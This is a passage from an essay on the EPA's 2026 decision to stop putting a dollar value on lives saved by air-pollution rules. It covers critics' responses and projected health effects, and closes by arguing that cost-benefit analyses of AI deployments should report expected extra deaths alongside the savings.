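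Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, partly defended the agency in an NPR report carried by GBH. He said the agency must consider both costs and benefits, but no law specifies how, and it has regulated some toxic pollutants without pricing their effects. But he added that a sophisticated analysis has to try to monetize both.

Susan Dudley, who headed the White House's regulatory review office under Bush, agrees with some of the agency's complaints. In The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, she finds it hard to believe that this one pollutant accounts for half the measured benefits of all federal regulation. She thinks that cautious assumptions pile up and that a single VSL overstates the gain when the people saved are very old, but she would correct the estimates rather than drop them. The law professor Cary Coglianese makes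 the same point more sharply in The Regulatory Review's *The Opposite of Smart Regulation* (2026). He argues that an agency worried about single figures should publish a range, and that zero "is a point estimate, too".

The agency's account of its own history is also disputable. According to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. Costs are also uncertain, but the turbine analysis covered that uncertainty in about six lines and still reported costs in dollars.

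Environmental groups condemned the EPA's decision to stop putting a price on lives saved by limiting air pollution, because they expected the agency to use it to weaken rules. Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis?* observes that, in theory, critics of pricing should have welcomed the decision. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email showing that political appointees planned to put the language about uncertain benefits into all new clean-air rules.

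Much larger rollbacks followed in 2026, and in November Resources for the Future estimated their effects on health. For the repeal of greenhouse gas limits on power plants, *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the lost health benefits alone at more than double the agency's estimate of the savings. It estimates that the repeal and the vehicle rollbacks, one of which is still only a proposal, would together cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. Courts may limit the rollbacks. In June an appeals court refused to let the agency abandon its 2024 soot standard (Daly 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). The agency had argued that its previous leaders were unreasonable to ignore costs to business, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out the value of lives.

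The episode counts against Kelman's fear that a price makes people value life less, because removing the price made the deaths easier to overlook. It isn't a fair test of everything he wanted, though. He accepted modest efforts to measure costs and benefits, so long as nobody put dollar prices on things like lives, so officials would still have weighed a number of deaths against a sum of money. In the turbine analysis they had a sum of money, some tons of gas and a list of diseases, but no number of deaths.

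### If savings have a price and deaths don't

If an analysis of AI puts a price on the savings but not on the deaths, it in effect sets *V* to zero in the basic rule, so any saving justifies any number of deaths.

Leaving out the extra deaths does the most damage where labour is cheap. The shuttle with two extra deaths passes the cost-benefit test at a saving of $10 an hour even if the analyst counts them, but at $1 it passes only if she leaves them out. A city that replaced its worst-paid workers first would make this error repeatedly, and each deployment would appear to save a little money.

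A city that objects to pricing lives can still account for deaths by reporting their number alongside the savings. Its analysts could write that the system would save $10 million over 10 million hours and that about two more people would die. The council might reject the system because it considers $5 million in savings per additional death too little, or because it thinks no amount would be enough, but it would know about the deaths before deciding.
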